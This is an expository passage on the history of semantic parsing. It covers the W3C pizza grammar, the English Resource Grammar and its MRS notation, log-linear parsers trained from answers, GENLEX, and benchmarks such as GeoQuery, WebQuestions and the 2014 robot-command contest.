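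One of W3C's examples is a grammar for food orders. Its top rule consists of the words "I would like a", a drink, the word "and", and some pizzas. If the customer asks for "a coca cola and three large pizzas with pepperoni and mushrooms", the rules produce this:

| Words | Rule | Value from the tag |
|---|---|---|
| coca cola | Kind of drink | coke |
| (no size given) | Size of drink | medium |
| three | Number | 3 |
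| large | Size of pizza | large |
| pepperoni and mushrooms | Toppings | A list of the two |

The top rule then collects these values into an object with two parts, drink and pizza, that the ordering program can use directly.

Tags can also do arithmetic. Capacity's *Intro to Semantic Interpretation*, documentation for a speech product that uses these grammars, explains how a grammar turns a spoken number into 212. The tag in the rule for hundreds multiplies the 2 by 100, and other rules add the 12. The documentation recommends keeping such calculations inside the grammar, because they make sense only alongside their rules and have to change if someone reorganizes those rules.

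The pizza grammar accepts 4,800 different orders with exactly two toppings, and each has a single reading. A broad grammar of English would have to allow for more readings. For example, "a coca cola and three large pizzas with pepperoni and mushrooms" could in principle describe a coca cola with pepperoni in it. The pizza grammar can't produce that reading because it has no rule for putting toppings on a drink.

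The drawback is that customers must use wording the grammar allows. As written, it accepts only the plural "pizzas" and requires at least two toppings, so it rejects "one large pizza with mushrooms" but accepts "one large pizzas with mushrooms and mushrooms". It also rejects orders that include only a drink or mention the pizza first. W3C wrote the grammar to illustrate the format, and a restaurant's developers would presumably fix these gaps. Each gap is easy to fix, but someone has to anticipate it or find it in a record of failed calls.

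### The English Resource Grammar

The English Resource Grammar (ERG) is an attempt to write down the grammar of ordinary English once, for any application. Its developers began in 1993. *The ERG at MRP 2019* (Oepen and Flickinger, 2019) estimates that by 2019 they had spent more than thirty person-years on the grammar and its collection of analysed sentences.

The ERG follows head-driven phrase structure grammar, a linguistic theory. Every word and phrase has a bundle of features that includes its grammatical category, the phrases it still needs and its meaning. A rule can join two phrases only if their features are compatible, and it then merges the two bundles. The ERG resembles CCG in this respect, but it has many more rules for particular constructions.

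*Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger 2024) reports about 300 such rules and a hand-built lexicon of 45,000 entries. Seventy of the rules join expressions with words like "and", and 35 handle fragments such as "Just one, please." The entries belong to 1,400 types, one of which might cover verbs with two objects. When a text has an ordinary noun or a name that the lexicon lacks, the system uses a statistical tagger to guess its part of speech and creates a temporary entry. The hand-built grammar therefore relies on a trained component even before choosing among readings.

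In a test on 1,993 newspaper sentences, the English Resource Grammar produced at least one analysis for 95.9 percent. It covered every sentence of five words or fewer, but only about three quarters of those with 41 to 50 words. A sentence counted as covered even if none of its analyses was correct.

After three decades of work, the grammar still had gaps. Flickinger ran it on examples from a standard reference work on English and found that it lacked the constructions in "The harder the task, the more she relished it" and "I gave $10 to Kim and $5 to Pat". It also lacked commands with a subject, such as "Somebody get me a screwdriver", which someone might well say to a robot. Of its 300 constructions, 30 occurred fewer than ten times each in over 114,000 sentences. As a grammar nears full coverage of English, its writer therefore has to spend a growing share of the work on constructions that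 people rarely use.

### What the ERG's meanings leave open

The ERG's logical forms use a notation called Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS). Packard (2014), in *UW-MRS*, used the ERG in the robot-command contest, where it produced an analysis for 91 percent of the test commands, and gives a simplified MRS for "drop the blue cube". With plainer labels, it looks like this:

`drop(e, x, y), you(x), blue(y), cube(y)`

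Here e is the act of dropping, x is the unstated "you" who drops the cube, and y is the cube. The toy robot's logical form for such a command nested one expression inside another, whereas an MRS is a flat list whose items are linked by shared variables.

A flat list makes it possible to leave some questions unanswered. "Every robot moved a cube" can mean that the robots all moved the same cube or that each moved a different one. Grammar doesn't settle which. A simplified MRS for the sentence has three pieces, two of them with a blank:

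```
every(x, robot(x), ___)
a(y, cube(y), ___)
move(e, x, y)
```

If "a" goes in the blank of "every", and "move" in the blank of "a", the result is

`every(x, robot(x), a(y, cube(y), move(e, x, y)))`

which means that for every robot there is some cube that it moved. The other order is

`a(y, cube(y), every(x, robot(x), move(e, x, y)))`

which means that some one cube was moved by them all. Real MRS structures use labels for these blanks, plus constraints on what may fill them. Course notes from the University of Washington specify that an MRS is well formed only if there is at least one way to complete it.

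Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues argue in *Minimal Recursion Semantics* (2005) that a representation should generally have as little structure as possible. The practical benefit is large, because a sentence with three words like "every" and "a" can have up to six scope orders, and listing them all would multiply the number of readings that prepositional phrases already produce. Many applications never need to choose among these orders. For example, the command about the pyramid has "the" in all three places, and when exactly one object matches each description, every order has the same meaning.

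MRS also leaves open the finer differences between word senses, as Oepen (2018) points out in *Holes in Meaning Construction with MRS*. The ERG has separate symbols for "look" and "look up", which differ in grammar, but it leaves questions such as whether an operation is surgical or military to a later program with knowledge of the subject. OntoAgent and TRIPS have to resolve such questions themselves.

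However, a single MRS cannot represent the different ways of attaching "on the gray one". They produce different lists, and the system still has to choose among them.

### How the ERG chooses a reading

The ERG itself has no rule for preferring one grammatical reading to another, so its developers get the preferences from people. Since about 2001, annotators have reviewed the ERG's parses of sentences and selected the intended analysis, or recorded that none was right. These annotations make up the Redwoods Treebank.

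A sentence can have hundreds or thousands of analyses, too many to read one by one. Oepen and Flickinger describe a tool that finds the points on which the analyses differ and presents each as a question, such as whether "crop" is a noun or a verb, or which word a phrase like "on the blue cube" belongs to. Each answer eliminates the analyses that conflict with it. Two or three answers would be enough to choose among the five readings of the pyramid command. When the developers change the grammar, they can carry most of these decisions over to the new version automatically.

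The developers then train a statistical model, using weighted features of each analysis, to give the chosen analyses higher probabilities than the rejected ones. Training requires both kinds because the model learns from the contrast. For a new sentence, the parser builds a compact store of all the analyses and uses the model to extract the best ones in order. In 2019 this took about four seconds for a typical long newspaper sentence.

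The ERG therefore combines a hand-written account of what is possible in English with a trained estimate of what is likely. Boxer, which Johan Bos described in 2008, instead relies on a trained CCG parser to choose the structure of the sentence. Hand-written rules then assign a logical meaning to each category and combine these meanings. Boxer's builders did not have to write a broad grammar, but if the parser attaches a phrase wrongly, the rules carry the error into the logical meaning.

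### The grammar and a parser trained on its output

By the late 2010s, researchers could test whether a neural network can learn to produce the ERG's meanings without the grammar. In *A Comparative Analysis of Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Semantic Parsers*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared ACE, a program that parses with the ERG, with their own neural parser. They trained the neural parser on 35,314 sentences from DeepBank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences for which annotators had selected ERG analyses.

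Both parsers produced graphs that simplify MRS by dropping most of the information about "every" and "a". The nodes are concepts and the arrows are roles, such as who did something and to what. The neural parser first labels every word with the concepts it contributes, so "introduced" in "the drug was introduced" gets both a concept for introducing and a marker for the passive. It then scores every possible arrow between two concepts and keeps the best ones. It has no grammar rules, but it uses ELMo, an early language model already trained on about a billion words of text.

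The overall score is an F1 score for the nodes and arrows that match the correct graph:

| Parser | Score |
|---|---|
| Neural parser with ELMo | 95.05 |
| ACE, only on sentences it could parse | 94.61 |
| Neural parser with simpler word vectors instead of ELMo | 93.78 |
| ACE, on all sentences | 93.69 |

The neural parser beat ACE by 1.36 points across all sentences. About two thirds of that margin came from the just over 1% of sentences for which ACE returned nothing. On the rest, the neural parser led by only 0.44 points, and the version without ELMo scored below ACE. The neural parser also had a small advantage because it was given the correct division of each sentence into words.

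The test favored ACE in another way. DeepBank had already lost about 11 percent of its sentences before the comparison, and because its analyses were selected from the ERG's output, it couldn't include a sentence for which the ERG had no acceptable analysis. The grammar could therefore produce the correct graph for nearly every test sentence, and most of ACE's errors must have been failures to choose it. In effect, the overall scores compare a neural network's choices with those of an older statistical ranker, and they provide little evidence about the limits of hand-written rules.

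Tests on particular constructions are more informative. These figures are percentages:

| Construction | Example | ACE | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Donald Trump | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Noun compounds | pilot union | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| Verb with all its roles | Mike gave them to a new bureaucracy | 85.3 | 81.8 |
| "It" with no referent | It is suggested that the flight was canceled | 91 | 74 |
| Causing motion | The audience laughed Bob off the stage | 41.1 | 55.0 |
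| Making one's way | Frank dug his way out of prison | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Shared object, far verb | Humboldt supported and worked with other scientists | 43 | 32 |

The neural parser was better at names and compounds, which it could usually identify from neighbouring words. It learned these from little data, and Cao and colleagues found that training on even a small part of the training set gave good results.

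ACE did better on the test that required a parser to find a verb and get all of its roles right. A grammar has an advantage here because its rules build the whole structure together. The neural parser scores each arrow mostly on its own, so it can produce arrows that are individually likely but don't together describe a sensible event. Cao and colleagues conclude that the hand-built system gives more coherent structures, and suggest that this could matter for drawing inferences from a text. It would also matter for a program that acts on commands, which has to get the destination right as well as the verb.

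Both parsers did worse on rare constructions. The training data had only 12 examples like "laughed Bob off the stage" and none like "dug his way out". The neural parser still did better than ACE on the first kind, where the verb causes motion, perhaps because it could build on similar sentences with more ordinary verbs. The ERG handles such uses by listing extra senses for individual verbs, so it fails when nobody has listed "laugh" as a way of moving someone. TRIPS has a general hand-written rule for this pattern, which suggests that the weakness lies in how this part of the ERG was written rather than in hand-written rules generally.

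Both parsers had difficulty linking related words that were far apart. ACE more often found links that crossed another verb, such as the one between "supported" and "scientists" in the sentence about Humboldt. The neural parser did better, by 56 to 50, on verbs separated from their objects by an interruption, as in "The story shows, through flashbacks, the different histories". Both missed nearly all the links between main clauses and loosely attached ones like "each team facing other teams twice", with ACE finding 6 percent and the neural parser 3 percent.

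The ERG did slightly better in a second comparison from the same year. In an international contest that included these graphs, Oepen and Flickinger, who had worked on the ERG for many years, ran it outside the official competition and scored 95.2. The best neural entry, from Peking University, extended Cao and colleagues' parser and scored 94.5. Oepen and Flickinger acknowledged that some parts of the scoring might favour the ERG, because the correct answers follow its conventions for labels. The neural entry was marginally better at the arrows.

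The contest also included 100 sentences from *The Little Prince*, which are much shorter than newspaper sentences and quite different in style. The ERG's score rose to 95.9 on these sentences, while the neural entry's fell to 92.8. Both the neural parser and the ERG's ranker had learned mainly from newspaper text, so the most likely explanation is that the grammar's rules carried over to a children's story better than the learned patterns did, though 100 sentences are too few to be sure.

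Neural parsers came this close by learning from analyses produced with the hand-built grammar, rather than from its rules. People wrote the rules, the rules generated candidate analyses, and other people picked the correct ones. Once trained on these, a neural parser could return a graph for any sentence, including those that the ERG could not parse, but DeepBank has no correct graphs to check those against.

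## Learning word meanings and weights from examples

The English Resource Grammar's ranker learned from analyses that people had chosen, and the grammar itself took decades to write. Most trained semantic parsers of the early 2010s had no such grammar. Their builders wrote a few rules, had a program propose many more, and trained weights to separate good analyses from bad ones. Some of these parsers learned from questions paired only with their answers.

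### Seven rules, one of them wrong

Liang explains the method with the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" and a grammar of seven rules. Each rule matches some words or phrases and gives the result a category and a meaning. The categories include NP for noun phrases and QP for phrases like "less than 10".

| Rule | What it matches | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | prime | NP | `primes` |
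| R2 | 10 | NP | `10` |
| R3 | less than + NP with meaning z | QP | `(−∞, z)` |
| R4 | NP with meaning y + QP with meaning z | NP | `y ∩ z` |
| R5 | largest + NP with meaning z | NP | `max(z)` |
| R6 | largest + NP with meaning z | NP | `min(z)` |
| R7 | What is the + NP with meaning z + ? | Complete question | `z` |

R6 is wrong, since "largest" never means "smallest". It is included because a program that does not yet have a meaning for "largest" can start with both possibilities and use the training examples to choose between them.

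A derivation is a series of rule applications that turns the sentence into a logical form. In the correct derivation, R1 to R4 turn "prime less than 10" into `primes ∩ (−∞, 10)`. R5 then takes the largest member, 7, and R7 completes the question. The wrong derivation uses R6 instead of R5 and gives the smallest member, 2.

### From weights to probabilities

To choose between derivations, the parser describes each one by a list of numbers called features. In this example, the features count how many times the derivation uses each of the seven rules:

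```
correct derivation:  [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1]
wrong derivation:    [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1]
```

Every feature has a weight. The parser multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to get the derivation's score. A log-linear model, which nearly all semantic parsers of the period used, turns these scores into probabilities:

`p(d) = exp(score(d)) / Σ exp(score(d′))`

Here exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s, and the sum covers every derivation d′ of the sentence. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1.

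Suppose R5 has a weight of +1, R6 has −1 and the others have 0. The correct derivation then scores 1 and the wrong one −1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, the correct derivation has a probability of 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37), or 0.88, and the wrong one has 0.12. The weights of the other five rules don't affect these probabilities, because both derivations use those rules equally.

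Counting the rules used in each derivation is often not enough to identify the correct one. Strictly, the seven rules in Liang's example also let a parser combine "largest" with "prime" first and attach "less than 10" afterwards, though Liang leaves this possibility out. This derivation and the correct one both use the same rules once each, so their scores are equal whatever the weights are.

Parsers therefore need other features. Some depend on the result of executing the logical form. For example, a logical form meaning "the largest prime" has no value because there is no largest prime, and the parser can learn to avoid such forms. A robot's parser can penalize a command to pick up a cup when there is no cup. Other features record that a certain word appears in the sentence and a certain predicate in the logical form, or that the two are spelled almost the same.

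### Beam search

A parser usually builds derivations from the bottom up. It finds the possible analyses of "prime" and "10", then combines them into analyses of longer stretches until it has covered the whole sentence. Church and Patil showed that the number of analyses can grow exponentially with sentence length.

If the features only concern individual rules, the parser can save work by keeping just the best analysis for each category and stretch of words. This shortcut fails when the parser is learning from answers. For example, two analyses of "largest prime less than 10" are both noun phrases, but one leads to 7 and the other to 2, so discarding the lower-scoring one could lose the right answer.

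For each stretch of words, beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring analyses, typically 200, and discards the others. Before training, the two analyses above would be tied, so a parser with a limit of one might keep the one with `min` and never reach 7. A limit of 200 makes such errors rarer, but they can still happen in a long sentence with many possible word meanings.

### Learning from answers alone

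Writing a logical form for every training question takes an expert, but many people can supply the answer. When the program has only the answer, 7, it runs the logical form of every derivation it has found and notes which ones return 7. Training then tries to make the total probability of those derivations as high as possible. Over all the training questions, it maximizes

`O = Σᵢ log Pᵢ`

where Pᵢ is the total probability of the derivations of question i that return the correct answer.

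The usual way to do this is to go through the questions several times, changing the weights slightly after each one:

`new weights = old weights + η × Σ (q(d) − p(d)) × features(d)`

The sum is over the derivations d of the question, and η, a small number such as 0.1, sets the size of the change. p(d) is the current probability of derivation d. To get q(d), the program sets the probability of every derivation with a wrong answer to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

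If all the weights start at zero, the two derivations of the question about primes each have a probability of 0.5. Only one returns 7, so q is 1 for that derivation and 0 for the other. The update adds 0.05 to the weight of R5 and subtracts 0.05 from the weight of R6, while the changes to the other weights cancel out. This raises the probability of the correct derivation from 0.5 to about 0.525. After about 40 such updates, the weights are close to +1 and −1.

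Liang also gives an example with four derivations, of which the middle two return the right answer:

| Derivation | Current probability, p | Returns the right answer | q | q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | No | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | No | 0 | −0.3 |

Derivations 2 and 3 had a combined probability of 0.5, so the program doubles the probability of each. The update then favours their features over those of derivations 1 and 4.

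This procedure may not find the best possible weights, because it can settle on weights that no small change would improve. It also requires the parser to find some right answers at the start. *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2011) describes a parser trained on questions about United States geography. With all weights at zero and a limit of 100 candidates, the parser found a right answer for only 29 percent of the training questions. It trained on these and skipped the rest. Training on the easy questions improved the weights enough for the parser to search more effectively for answers to the hard ones, and the share rose to 66 percent and then to 95 percent over the next few rounds.

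### Right answers from wrong logical forms

An answer is weaker evidence than a logical form because different logical forms can return the same answer. Suppose a training question is "What is the largest state?" and the answer is Alaska. Alaska has the largest area but also the highest mountain, so a logical form for "the state with the highest point" returns the right answer too. The program cannot detect the error from this question alone.

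The program may even rank the wrong form above the correct one. In the table above, suppose derivation 2 has the wrong meaning and returns the right answer by luck, while derivation 3 has the correct meaning. The update weights derivation 2 four times as heavily as derivation 3 because derivation 2 was already more probable. Training on the same question again will not correct this mistake.

Other questions can expose a wrong meaning. The largest state bordering Oklahoma is Texas, but the one with the highest point is Colorado, so a parser that has confused size with height will get this question wrong and adjust its weights. Common words like "largest" appear in enough different questions for such errors to show up, but a word that appears only once or twice in the training data may keep a wrong meaning. Some questions don't change the weights at all. The largest prime less than 3 is also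 the smallest, so R5 and R6 both return 2.

The problem is common in directions for getting around a building, because many descriptions can lead to the same place. When Artzi and Zettlemoyer trained their parser only on final positions, it reached the right position for 77.6 percent of test sentences but produced the correct logical form for only 44 percent of a smaller sample. Some of the mismatched forms may have been harmless, since instructions often contain redundant details, but others could fail in a different building.

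### GENLEX with logical forms

The grammar for the question about primes already had a meaning for every important word, as well as a wrong one for "largest". A real application needs thousands of such entries, written by hand or generated automatically. GENLEX, a procedure that Zettlemoyer and Collins first published in 2005, generates many possible CCG entries, and training then picks out the useful ones.

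The original version of GENLEX starts from a sentence and its logical form. It applies ten hand-written rules to the logical form to produce categories and their meanings. For example, one rule makes a noun phrase from every name, and another makes a transitive verb from every relation between two things. GENLEX then pairs each category and its meaning with every phrase in the sentence.

For "Utah borders Idaho" and `borders(utah, idaho)`, the rules produce six meanings. The sentence has six phrases, counting single words and the whole sentence, so GENLEX generates 36 entries by pairing each phrase with each meaning. Three of the entries are right, and the wrong ones include one in which "borders" means Idaho.

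To find the right entries, the program parses each training sentence with all its candidates and keeps only the entries used in the most probable parse that leads to the correct logical form. It then retrains the weights and repeats the process. The program is unlikely to keep an entry in which "borders" means Idaho, because that entry does not help with other sentences about borders. On the geography questions, GENLEX proposed an average of 394 entries per sentence, of which the program kept about five. The program learned that "run through" means `traverse`, and that "the largest", "the highest" and "the longest" refer to size, elevation and length.

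### GENLEX without logical forms

Artzi and Zettlemoyer had no logical forms for most of their training sentences, only the directions, a starting point, and either the route a person took or its endpoint. GENLEX could no longer get the relevant predicates from the logical form, so it had to consider all of them.

Their version begins with the 141 entries they wrote by hand and makes templates by removing specific symbols from them. For instance, the entry for "chair" is a noun with the meaning `λx. chair(x)`, which becomes a template for nouns with the meaning `λx. ___(x)`. An entry with several symbols can produce several templates, depending on which symbols the program removes; the entry for "facing" produces seven.

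The program then fills each blank with every symbol of the right type and pairs the result with every phrase of up to four words. If it has no entry for "sofa" in "move to the sofa", its candidates include entries in which "sofa" means a sofa, a chair, a lamp or a hall. They also include useless entries in which "to the" means a lamp. A single sentence often produced nearly 100,000 candidates. For an eight-word sentence, which has 26 phrases of up to four words, that would be nearly 4,000 possible meanings per phrase.

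Parsing with so many entries would take too long, so the program first replaces all symbols of the same type with a single placeholder. For example, "sofa means a chair" and "sofa means a lamp" become the same entry. The program parses the sentence with these simplified entries and keeps the ones from parses that score clearly higher than the best parse already known to work. It then puts the specific symbols back.

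Next, the program parses the sentence again, allowing at most one new entry in each parse, and carries out the 250 highest-scoring results in the simulated building. It checks which ones match the person's route or end in the right place. It then adds the entries from the best successful parse to the lexicon. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that successful parses score higher than failed ones by a clear margin.

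If the program reads "sofa" as a lamp, it will probably go to the wrong place, and the entry will fail. But if the sofa stands where two halls cross, an entry that defines "sofa" as a junction might succeed. The limit of one new entry per parse makes such mistakes less likely, because the rest of the parse must use words the program already knows. With this limit, the program may not be able to use a sentence with several unknown words until it has learned some of them from simpler sentences.

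### Lexicons from translation and splitting

Other parsers derived their entries without CCG templates. In *Learning for Semantic Parsing and Natural Language Generation Using Statistical Machine Translation*, Wong (2007) treated the formal language as a foreign language. Wong's system, WASP, used translation software to link the words of each training sentence to parts of its logical form.

One set of examples came from a contest in which people wrote instructions for simulated soccer players. From a sentence that includes "our player 4 has the ball", WASP could learn that

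`TEAM player NUMBER has the ball`

corresponds to `(bowner TEAM {NUMBER})`, where `bowner` means the owner of the ball. The rule then works for any team and any player. Translation software looks for matching words, however, and sometimes there are none. A coach who says "the goalie" means the goalie on the coach's own team, so the formal instruction specifies the team although the English does not.

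Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System*, started with whole sentences and split them into smaller pieces. Their training data paired "exit the room and go left" with

`(do-sequentially (take-unique-exit) (turn-left))`

The program splits the sentence and the robot code in different ways and counts which pieces occur together across the training data. From this sentence alone, "left" could mean any part of the code. Over many sentences, the word appears mostly with `turn-left`, so that pairing gets a high starting weight.

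With both methods, people don't have to write a lexicon, but they must still annotate every training sentence with a logical form. Matuszek and colleagues also added some knowledge by hand. They treated number words as interchangeable, so the parser could handle "the ninth door" after seeing "the third door". When a sentence failed to parse, they had the parser try synonyms from a dictionary.

### What people still wrote

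Artzi and Zettlemoyer's program learned that a certain word means a chair, but they supplied the predicate `chair` themselves, along with others such as `move` and `to`. They also supplied the executor that gives each predicate its effect in the simulated building, and wrote the rules for what to do when directions leave something out, such as a turn the robot must make before it can move forward.

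The seed lexicon had 141 entries, taken from 12 of the 337 training sets of directions, which were chosen to include two from each person who had written directions. Every learned entry had to fit one of the seed lexicon's templates. Building the seed lexicon took little labour compared with the TRIPS lexicon, but it required someone who understood CCG.

Zettlemoyer and Collins's ten rules imposed a similar limit. Their program could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run" because none of the rules produced an entry for "run" that could connect with "through" at the beginning of the sentence. On average, it failed to parse 9.3 percent of its geography training questions. Someone had to write another rule to produce the missing entry, because more examples of the same kind would not have added it to the candidates.

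### Strict and loose grammars

A CCG entry specifies whether each of a word's inputs must appear to its left or right. This prevents many wrong parses, but it also prevents correct ones when people use an unexpected word order. Liang and colleagues used a looser lexicon that specifies only which predicates a word can introduce, and learned weights determine how the predicates fit together.

Some loose grammars have just two main rules, one that intersects two sets and one that joins a relation to a set. In their notation, `less.10` means the things that are less than 10, and ⊓ is intersection, so "prime less than 10" becomes `prime ⊓ less.10`. But the rules also allow `10 ⊓ less.prime`, which means the number 10, provided that it is less than some prime. This expression is valid and returns 10, but nobody would use the phrase to mean that, so the parser has to learn to give it a low score.

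An even looser grammar can add a predicate that is not tied to any particular word, so it can produce `prime ⊓ less.10` for "primes smaller than 10" even though "smaller" is missing from the lexicon. A learned weight may then connect "smaller" with `less`.

Because the parser can now add any predicate to any question, it produces a huge number of candidate logical forms. Builders limit these with type restrictions, which in Liang's example let a parser immediately reject a request for people whose birthplace is the number 4. The method works well when logical forms are short and the type restrictions are strong. Liang recommends CCG for complicated but well-formed sentences and looser grammars for untidy sentences with simple meanings.

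### Progress on GeoQuery

The geography questions, known as GeoQuery, allow a comparison over 15 years. The database has roughly 800 facts about states, cities, rivers and similar subjects. Researchers first collected 250 questions from students and translated them into logical forms by hand. They later added 630 more from other students and from people who used a trained parser on the web.

The database came with a hand-built question-answering program called Geobase, part of the Turbo Prolog 2.0 programming package. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, reported that their trained parser, Chill, outperformed Geobase. Mooney (2007), in *Learning for Semantic Parsing*, later compared Geobase with newer trained parsers on the 250 questions. He found that its precision was fairly high but its recall was very low, because it could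 not handle most of the ways students phrased their questions.

Training gave the parsers a real advantage over Geobase, but the comparison did not test how well a hand-built parser could do. The trained parsers learned from questions written by the same group of students who wrote the test questions, while Geobase was finished before the researchers collected any of them. Nobody had extended Geobase after each failure, as Woods had done with LUNAR.

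Chill learned rules instead of weights. It read a question from left to right and chose among steps such as adding a predicate or linking two variables. For each kind of step, it collected situations where the step had led to the correct query and situations where it had not, then looked for conditions that separated them. *Using Multiple Clause Constructors in Inductive Logic Programming for Semantic Parsing* (Tang and Mooney, 2001) combined two methods of finding these conditions in a system called Cocktail, which answered 79.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 71.0 and 67.5 percent for each method alone.

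The scores for the larger collection are percentages:

| Year | Parser | Learned from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Cocktail | Logical forms | 89.9 | 79.4 |
| 2005 | CCG parser with GENLEX | Logical forms | 96.3 | 79.3 |
| 2007 | WASP | Logical forms | 87.2 | 74.8 |
| 2007 | WASP, version with logical variables | Logical forms | Not given | 86.6 |
| 2011 | Liang and colleagues' parser | Answers | Not given | 88.6 |
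| 2011 | The same, with 22 more words defined by hand | Answers | Not given | 91.1 |

The test conditions varied somewhat. Tang and Mooney describe a collection of 1,000 questions, although later papers quote their scores alongside results for the 880-question set. Cocktail and WASP were tested ten times, each time on a different tenth of the questions, while the parsers from 2005 and 2011 were trained on 600 questions and tested on a fixed set of 280. Some researchers counted correct logical forms and others correct answers. Liang and colleagues judged that this difference in scoring mattered little, because one earlier parser scored 88.2 on logical forms and 88.9 on answers.

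That parser, which had learned from logical forms, had the best previous score. The 2.2-point lead over it in 2011 amounts to about six questions out of 280, so the difference in accuracy matters less than that a parser trained on answers could compete.

The parsers were also given different amounts of vocabulary. Cocktail had a hand-built lexicon that linked words to predicates, so its recall of 79.4 is less impressive than the almost identical figure for Zettlemoyer and Collins, whose parser started with only the names in the database and some general words such as "what". Their parser had the highest precision in the table, but it produced no logical form for about 18 percent of the test questions, which fits the pattern of a strict grammar.

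Liang and colleagues' basic parser started with names, about 20 general words such as "most", and software that recognized nouns and adjectives. At first, any noun or adjective could introduce any predicate on a list. The parser then learned, for example, that "area" goes with `area` much more often than with `city`. For the better version, the researchers specified the predicate for 22 words, such as `size` for "large".

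These 22 words added 2.5 points to the score after training on 600 questions. In a separate test with only 250 training questions, they added 8.3 points, raising the score from 78.9 to 87.2. A small amount of knowledge engineering therefore helped more when there were fewer examples. On the same test, an earlier system scored 80.4 when it learned from logical forms and 73.2 when it learned from answers. Answers were easier to collect, but less informative for that system.

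### Questions about everything in Freebase

GeoQuery has only 48 predicates apart from names. Freebase, a large public database with many contributors, covered a far wider range of subjects. Moving to Freebase made the vocabulary problem much harder, because a parser had to connect many more predicates with all the ways people refer to them.

In 2013, Berant and colleagues trained a parser on Freebase questions paired with answers but not logical forms. As Liang describes the approach, a crude grammar produces candidate logical forms, and the choice among them depends mostly on learned features. Statistics from large text collections also help connect ordinary phrases with predicates, so the parser does not have to learn all these links from the training questions.

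Their test, WebQuestions, consists of 5,810 questions that people had asked on the web, such as "what do australia call their money?" Liang's survey gives these figures for the best systems as of 2016:

| Questions | Number | Supplied with each question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 880 | Logical form or answer | About 90 |
| Free917, about Freebase | 917 | Logical form | 68 |
| WebQuestions, about Freebase | 5,810 | Answer | 52.5 |
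| WikiTableQuestions, about tables in Wikipedia | 22,033 | Answer | 37.1 |

The low score on WebQuestions comes from how the questions are worded. Their logic is mostly simpler than in GeoQuery, but their wording varies more, and the people who asked them did not have Freebase in mind. The score somewhat understates how well the parsers do, because the reference answers had to come from a single Freebase page, which left a noticeable number of them incomplete or wrong.

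WikiTableQuestions adds another difficulty, because its test questions are about tables that the parser has not seen in training. A parser may have to answer a question about runners' times without ever having seen a column with that label. The dataset has 25 times as many examples as GeoQuery, but the extra examples did not make up for this difficulty.

### Writing the logical forms first

Researchers normally collected questions and then worked out their meanings. In 2015, Wang, Berant and Liang reversed the order in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*. Their method starts with a short hand-written grammar that generates logical forms, each paired with clumsy but understandable English. Online workers then rewrite the English in their own words.

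For a calendar, the developer might write short phrases for the predicates, such as "meeting" and "start time". General rules for comparing, counting and combining things could then produce "meeting whose start time is after 4pm" and the matching database query. A worker might rewrite this as "Which meetings begin later than four?" The new sentence should have the same meaning, so it can go into the training data with the same query. The worker does not need to know any logic or even see the query.

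When the finished parser receives a new question, it generates possible queries, each with a clumsy English version, and looks for the version that best paraphrases the question. Liang points out that this turns much of the problem into comparing two pieces of English, for which far more training data exists than for matching questions to logical forms.

The researchers used the method to create 12,602 examples in eight sets, each covering a small subject. The average accuracy was 58.8 percent, far below the scores on GeoQuery, but a developer could set up a new subject much more quickly. The developer no longer had to predict every way of asking a question, but still had to decide what people could ask about. If the grammar had no rule for finding a free hour between two meetings, no worker would receive such a request to rewrite, and the parser would have no examples of it.

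## Hand-built and trained parsers tested on the same commands

The 2014 robot-command contest, the source of the sentence about the pyramid on the blue cube, tested hand-built parsers much more fairly than GeoQuery did. Every team received the same 2,500 commands with their correct translations and could use them to write rules, train a model, or both. The teams then ran their systems on another 909 commands.

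### The robot-arm contest

The commands came from an online game. Players saw a board of coloured blocks before and after a move and typed an instruction that would produce the change. Annotators translated these instructions by hand into Robot Control Language (RCL), a language of logical forms for this one robot. "Drop the blue cube" becomes

```
(event: (action: drop)
        (entity: (color: blue) (type: cube)))
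```

RCL has three actions. "Take" picks up a block, "drop" puts down a block that the gripper already holds, and "move" does both. A player who types "place the red block on the blue one" could therefore mean either "drop" or "move", depending on what the gripper is holding.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the annotators' RCL exactly. Dukes, who organized the contest, chose this strict rule because the simulator needs a complete command before it can do anything. Teams could report two scores, one of them with help from the planner, the program that checks whether a description or command makes sense on the current board. The scores are percentages of the 909 test commands:

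| System | How it was built | With planner | Without planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW-MRS | Hand-written grammar and rules, with a trained parser in reserve | 92.50 | 90.50 |
| AT&T | Trained | 87.35 | 60.84 |
| RoBox | Trained, using CCG | 86.80 | 79.21 |
| Shrdlite | Hand-written | 86.10 | 51.50 |
| KUL-Eval | Trained, using CCG | 71.29 | 57.76 |
| UWM | Trained | Not tested | 45.98 |

The winning system combined hand-built and trained methods. With the planner, the two trained systems, AT&T and RoBox, and the hand-written one, Shrdlite, scored within 11 commands of each other, which is close enough to call a tie. Without the planner, their scores were far apart.

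### From an English grammar to robot commands

The winner, UW-MRS, starts with the flat list that the English Resource Grammar (ERG) produces for a command. A simplified list for "drop the blue cube" is `drop(e, x, y), you(x), blue(y), cube(y)`. Packard wrote a program of about 1,500 lines to turn such lists into RCL. The program finds the main verb and looks it up in a short table of actions. For every verb relevant to the task, the third item in the brackets is the object to move, so the program takes y, looks up its noun and adds its colour. A fourth item is nearly always the destination. If there isn't one, the program uses the first prepositional phrase attached to the verb.

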